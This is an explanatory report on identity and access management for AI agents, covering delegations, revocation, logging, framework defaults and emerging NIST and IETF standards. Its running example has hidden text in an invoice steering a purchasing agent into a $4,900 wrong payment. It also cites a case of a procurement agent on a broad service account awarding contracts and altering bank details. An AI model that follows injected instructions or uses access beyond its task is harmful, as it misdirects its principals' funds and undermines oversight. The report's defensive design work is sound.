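Some descriptions fit both an honest and a harmful purpose, and the paper lists eight of them. One is "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean arranging community support or selling veterans' data to insurers. The keyword filter flagged none of the eight, and the trained model judged six of them neutral. More training is unlikely to solve this, because the honest and harmful requests use exactly the same words.

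## Agent identities in everyday identity and access management

The payment service's check is only reliable if someone keeps the records it uses up to date. If nobody records that Alice has left, the service will still treat her as a principal in good standing, however carefully its programmers wrote the check. Keeping these records is part of *identity and access management* (IAM), the practice of creating, limiting, reviewing and removing accounts and permissions. Companies already do this for their employees, and they need to do the same for *non-human identities*, the accounts and credentials that belong to software.

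| Record | Check that depends on it | Who learns of a change first |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents, each with a named owner | Whether an agent is in good standing | The agent's owner |
| Register of agents' keys | Whether the caller is the named agent | Whoever deploys the agent |
| List of grants and the delegations issued under each | Whether a grant is still in force | The principal |
| Notice that a person has left | Whether the principal is in good standing | The personnel department |

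Nobody listed in the last column runs the payment service, so a change that one of them knows about may never reach the service.

### The purchasing agent from registration to retirement

Suppose Dan, who works on the company's finance systems, sets up the purchasing agent in January. He enters its purpose and public key in the inventory and names himself as its owner. He is responsible for how the agent works, while Alice decides what it may do for her. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, says that "every agent should have a human owner."

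If Dan leaves out the key, the authorization server can't verify that the program asking for D-1 is the purchasing agent. It might put an impostor's key in the delegation. The payment service would then accept the impostor every time, and no later check could detect the mismatched actor.

Automatic registration can leave a server with many entries that can't be traced to any developer or company. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this problem in MCP, which let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials.

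Alice makes her grant in February. If the authorization server doesn't record the delegations it issues under that grant, they will still work after she withdraws it.

In April Dan lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details for a one-week clean-up, and forgets to remove the permission. In an *access review*, someone goes through an account's permissions at regular intervals. A review in July would show that the agent hasn't used this one for months. Without a review, none of the five faults appears, because the permission is genuine, but hidden text in an invoice could still make the agent use it.

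In August Dan moves to another department and Priya takes over the agent. Alice's grant doesn't depend on who owns the agent, so the payments should continue. If nobody takes over, warnings that the agent's certificate is about to expire still go to Dan. The certificate then expires, the service refuses genuine payments, and somebody in a hurry may give the agent a long-lived API key instead.

The payments have to stop when Alice herself leaves the company. Many companies send such changes from their personnel system to other services through SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts automatically. If the payment service isn't on the list of recipients, it won't detect that Alice's authority has been revoked. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM that gives agents their own type of record, with owners and group memberships, so that the same process could cover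 them.

In December the company replaces the agent. Revoking D-1 is not enough, because the agent is still registered and anyone with its key could ask for a new delegation. South recommends deleting the identity in the central system and notifying every connected service, so that no access list still contains it. But the company should keep the agent's old log entries and a record of its owner, because someone may question a payment a year later. It should also never reuse the identifier, because a forgotten access list could give the new agent the old one's permissions.

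### What an investigator can learn from the logs

Suppose the purchasing agent follows hidden text in an invoice and pays $4,900 into the wrong account at 11:00. The log entry depends on whose account the agent used:

```
Alice's own account       11:00  alice             paid 4,900 USD
Shared service account    11:00  finance-service   paid 4,900 USD
Agent's own identity      11:00  purchasing-agent  paid 4,900 USD for alice under D-1
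```

| Arrangement | What the entry establishes | What it leaves open | Cost of stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own account | Someone or something used Alice's access | Whether Alice or an agent made the payment | Alice can't work either |
| Shared service account | A program with the shared credential made the payment | Which program, and for whom | Every program on the account stops |
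| Agent's own identity, linked to Alice | Which agent paid, for whom and under which grant | Why the agent chose that account | Only the agent stops |

An agent that uses Alice's account is in effect impersonating her. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, but it makes an investigation hardest. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reported that giving agents personal or company credentials had quickly become common.

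A company can also end up with this arrangement by accident. An agent that runs on Alice's laptop under her local account can act as her even if she never gave it a password. South gives another example, agents that operate a web browser. They click the same buttons a person would, so a service can hardly distinguish them from the user. NIST suggests running local agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach.

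*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives an invented example of the shared arrangement. A team in a hurry connects a procurement agent to an existing service account with broad permissions. Within two weeks, the agent has awarded contracts without competition and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically. Investigators have only chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which gives a clear account by itself. The agent also has no named sponsor they could ask.

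The third arrangement gives the best log, but the entry still doesn't show why the agent made the payment. To find the hidden text, the investigator needs the invoice as the agent read it. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST for records that distinguish human intent from agent execution. For Alice's company, this means storing her instruction and the agent's sources with the payment record.

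An agent can have its own identity without a link to a person, which South calls an enhanced service account. The agent's token describes its model, provider and version. South expects this to be the most likely arrangement in companies in the near term. It suits a nightly job that updates exchange rates for everyone. It isn't enough for Alice's payments, because a service that identifies only the agent can't detect that Alice has left.

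Older services may accept only an API key. South proposes a gateway that checks the agent's full token and then uses the key on its behalf. The old service will log only the key, so the gateway has to log the rest, preferably with a request number that appears in both logs. When an agent works across companies, each company has only its own part of the record. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, therefore treats reconstructing a chain as something to design for in advance.

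### Which habits from service accounts still work

Rotation works for agents' keys as it does for signing keys. It is easier when each agent has its own key, because replacing a shared key means updating every program that uses it at the same time. *Least privilege*, the rule that an account should have only the permissions it needs, matters more for agents than for people. An employee may never notice an unnecessary permission, but according to NIST, an agent tries several routes to its goal and may find forgotten permissions and credentials that someone left accessible.

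Access reviews carry over less easily, because they assume a fairly stable list of accounts. Suppose the company starts a new copy of the payment agent for each batch of invoices, 50 times a day. Over a quarter with 65 working days, that makes 3,250 copies, nearly all of them gone before the review, so nobody can usefully review them one by one. The reviewer should instead check the template used to start the copies, along with its owner and permissions. The log still has to identify each copy, or an investigator won't know which of that day's 50 copies made a payment.

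NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper for its agent identity project, asks whether the data that describe an agent should be fixed or depend on its task. Both seem necessary, because the template needs a lasting identity so that someone can own it, and each copy needs a temporary one.

Sub-agents are hard to review because their authority comes from delegations and may not appear in the list of account permissions. A reviewer who reads only that list would miss the bank's currency agent, so the review also has to cover active delegations and the right to make new ones.

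Authority that depends on a task is the hardest to fit into everyday identity and access management. Suppose the company cancels a purchasing project on Friday. On Sunday night, the key system gives the project's agent a new key on schedule. A reviewer on Monday would find a recently rotated key, a named owner and no excessive permissions, although the agent no longer has any reason to run. The grant should end when the project-tracking system sends notice of the cancellation, just as a grant for a completed task should end on notice from another system.

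More approval requests are a poor substitute for that notice. NIST compares agents that ask too often to attackers who flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. People get into the habit of clicking "allow", so the record of their approval proves very little.

### Extending existing standards or building new ones

In its August post, NIST says that agents mostly revive old problems: shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions. OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP already provide short-lived credentials that are restricted to one recipient and tied to a key. NIST accepts that these standards will have to evolve, but wants new protocols to build on them.

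Several readers disagreed in the comments below the post. One argued that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies wanted a separate decision, for each consequential act, on whether an identified agent has the authority to perform it. A commenter from the company Hushmesh argued that an agent depends on the administrators, key storage and policy systems of whoever runs it, and that a company that accepts requests from other companies' agents depends on all of those too. Hushmesh wants a new architecture in which cryptographic identifiers link agents to people, organisations and authority so that others can verify these dependencies.

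The first two objections are right about the limits of identity, but answering them doesn't require new identity standards. A payment service can decide on each payment separately and still use OAuth to find out who is calling. The Hushmesh objection is harder to answer. With better identifiers, Alice's company could see which bank systems it relies on, but not whether the bank's administrators are careful. Hushmesh and some of the other commenters may be right, but they were also describing their own products or proposals, which gives them a reason to find the existing standards inadequate.

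South's paper finds that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent serves a user who is present and stays within one organisation's systems. They may fall short when agents work across organisations, run unattended for long periods, or serve several people at once. SPIFFE has a similar limit because it relies on controlling the machines where the agent runs, which an outside company can't inspect. South also warns against each vendor building its own identity system, because developers would have to connect to every one and each would have its own weaknesses.

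Extending the existing standards is the better choice for Alice's company because it runs both the agents and the payment service. The argument for something new is stronger when the agents and the service belong to different organisations. It can also apply within one government. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

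### What agent frameworks leave to the developer

Good standards don't help if developers build on software that doesn't implement them. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examined the default protection that three agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules provide against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

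| System | How the researchers examined it | Default protection |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent in place of a language model | None against any of the four |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code that runs tools | None against any of the four |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code that runs tools | None against any of the four |
| MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial, against stolen tokens only |

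MCP gets partial credit because each token must specify the server that may accept it. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Products built with them can still be protected, but every developer has to add the protection, and some will forget.

The researchers also compared nine standards and formats against eight requirements, such as narrowing authority at each delegation, revocation and enforcement outside the model. None met all eight. Most of the parts existed, but no common profile combined them for authority that passes between agents. The ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications and are not entirely consistent. For example, MCP is listed as partially supporting key rotation and revocation in one table, but as not supporting them in another.

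To show that the parts fit together, they wrote an authorization broker of about 160 lines, which sits between agents and tools. It stopped their versions of all four attacks and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. Some of the other results are weaker evidence. The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but random guessing has practically no chance against any sound signature. A compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token, but both figures follow from the set-up, since the broker permits only the delegated task and the shared token permits everything.

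The broker also can't stop a confused deputy whose harmful act is within the delegated task, such as the $4,900 payment. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They have not yet connected the broker to the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

Measurements of running systems also suggest that developers often leave the protection out. In a 2026 study cited in *Delegation Without Trust*, H. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 MCP servers on the internet and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw in how they authenticated callers. Anyone can reach these servers, so the figures may not hold for servers inside companies.

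### Adding agents without changing human permissions

A company with thousands of permissions for its employees will not want to rewrite them for agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, June 2026) proposes adding a layer for agents on top of the existing rules. The method works with systems that store permissions as relationships, such as "Alice is a viewer of the contracts folder". The layer adds agents, their working sessions, and *scopes*, which represent parts of the organisation such as a department or project.

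An agent may open the folder if it meets both of these conditions:

- A chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person who may open the folder.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the folder.

If *H* is the set of people who already have the permission, *D* the agents with a delegation chain from someone in *H*, and *S* the agents with a suitable session, the new set of permitted users is

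$$H\cup(D\cap S)$$

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, prove that the layer never gives a person access or takes it away, because the second part of the formula contains only agents. They also prove that every permitted agent has a delegation chain from a person who currently holds the permission. If Alice loses her access to the folder, her agents lose theirs at the next check, unless someone else's delegation also covers them. Nobody has to find and revoke the delegations first. This handles a revoked principal well, provided someone removes Alice's permissions when she leaves.

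The formula can fail when people with different permissions share an agent. Suppose Alice is allowed to open the contracts folder and Bob isn't, but both have delegated to the same agent. If Bob asks the agent for a contract, the published check considers only the agent and the folder, so it passes because of Alice's delegation, and the agent becomes a confused deputy for Bob. The company can prevent this by including the requester in the check or by giving each person a separate copy of the agent. South also lists agents that serve groups with different permissions as a problem that no popular protocol solves.

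The basic rules also use one kind of delegation for every permission. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that may only read documents can't change code, because its delegation is for reading. But under the rules as printed, an agent with a delegation from someone who can view and edit a folder would get both permissions, unless a condition on the delegation prevents it. A company that wants read-only agents has to write that condition itself.

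Ibrahim and Li measured the delay the layer adds, using synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with the layer and 5.3 without it. The average check took 2.2 times as long with the layer, so a minority of checks slowed down much more than the median check. Part of the increase may come from the test design, because a fifth of the operations in the runs with the layer changed the stored relationships, while the runs without it only read them. Even so, the delay is small for an agent that pays invoices. Real companies have messier permissions than the synthetic data, so the slow checks are the ones to measure before adopting the method.

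### The present state of the standards

The parts that Alice's company needs most are finished, while much of the work specific to agents is not:

| Work | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, DPoP and tokens tied to client certificates | Delegation and proof of possession | Finished IETF standards, from 2020 and 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | One updated version of the OAuth rules, on which MCP relies | IETF draft at the end of August 2026 |
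| MCP authorization | Access from agents to tools | Revised on 28 July 2026, with no rule for narrowing authority between agents |
| WIMSE | Identity for programs that work across several systems | "Emerging" in August 2026, according to NIST |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Using a company login to get tokens for another application | "Emerging" in August 2026, according to NIST |
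| Agent records in SCIM | Creating and removing agents' accounts automatically | Experimental draft in October 2025 |

NIST's agent identity project is still at an early stage. The central idea of its February 2026 concept paper is that agents should be identifiable entities in a company's systems, not anonymous automation under shared credentials (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on 10 November about the next steps. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agents.

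NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Two of the five planned versions cover single agents and groups of agents, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens. A company that based its key rotation periods on the December 2025 draft should check them against the final version.

A company that builds on one of the unfinished drafts should expect to change its software when the draft changes or lapses. It can reduce that work by keeping the agent's identifier, owner, key and grants in its own inventory and producing tokens from those records in whatever format a service requires.
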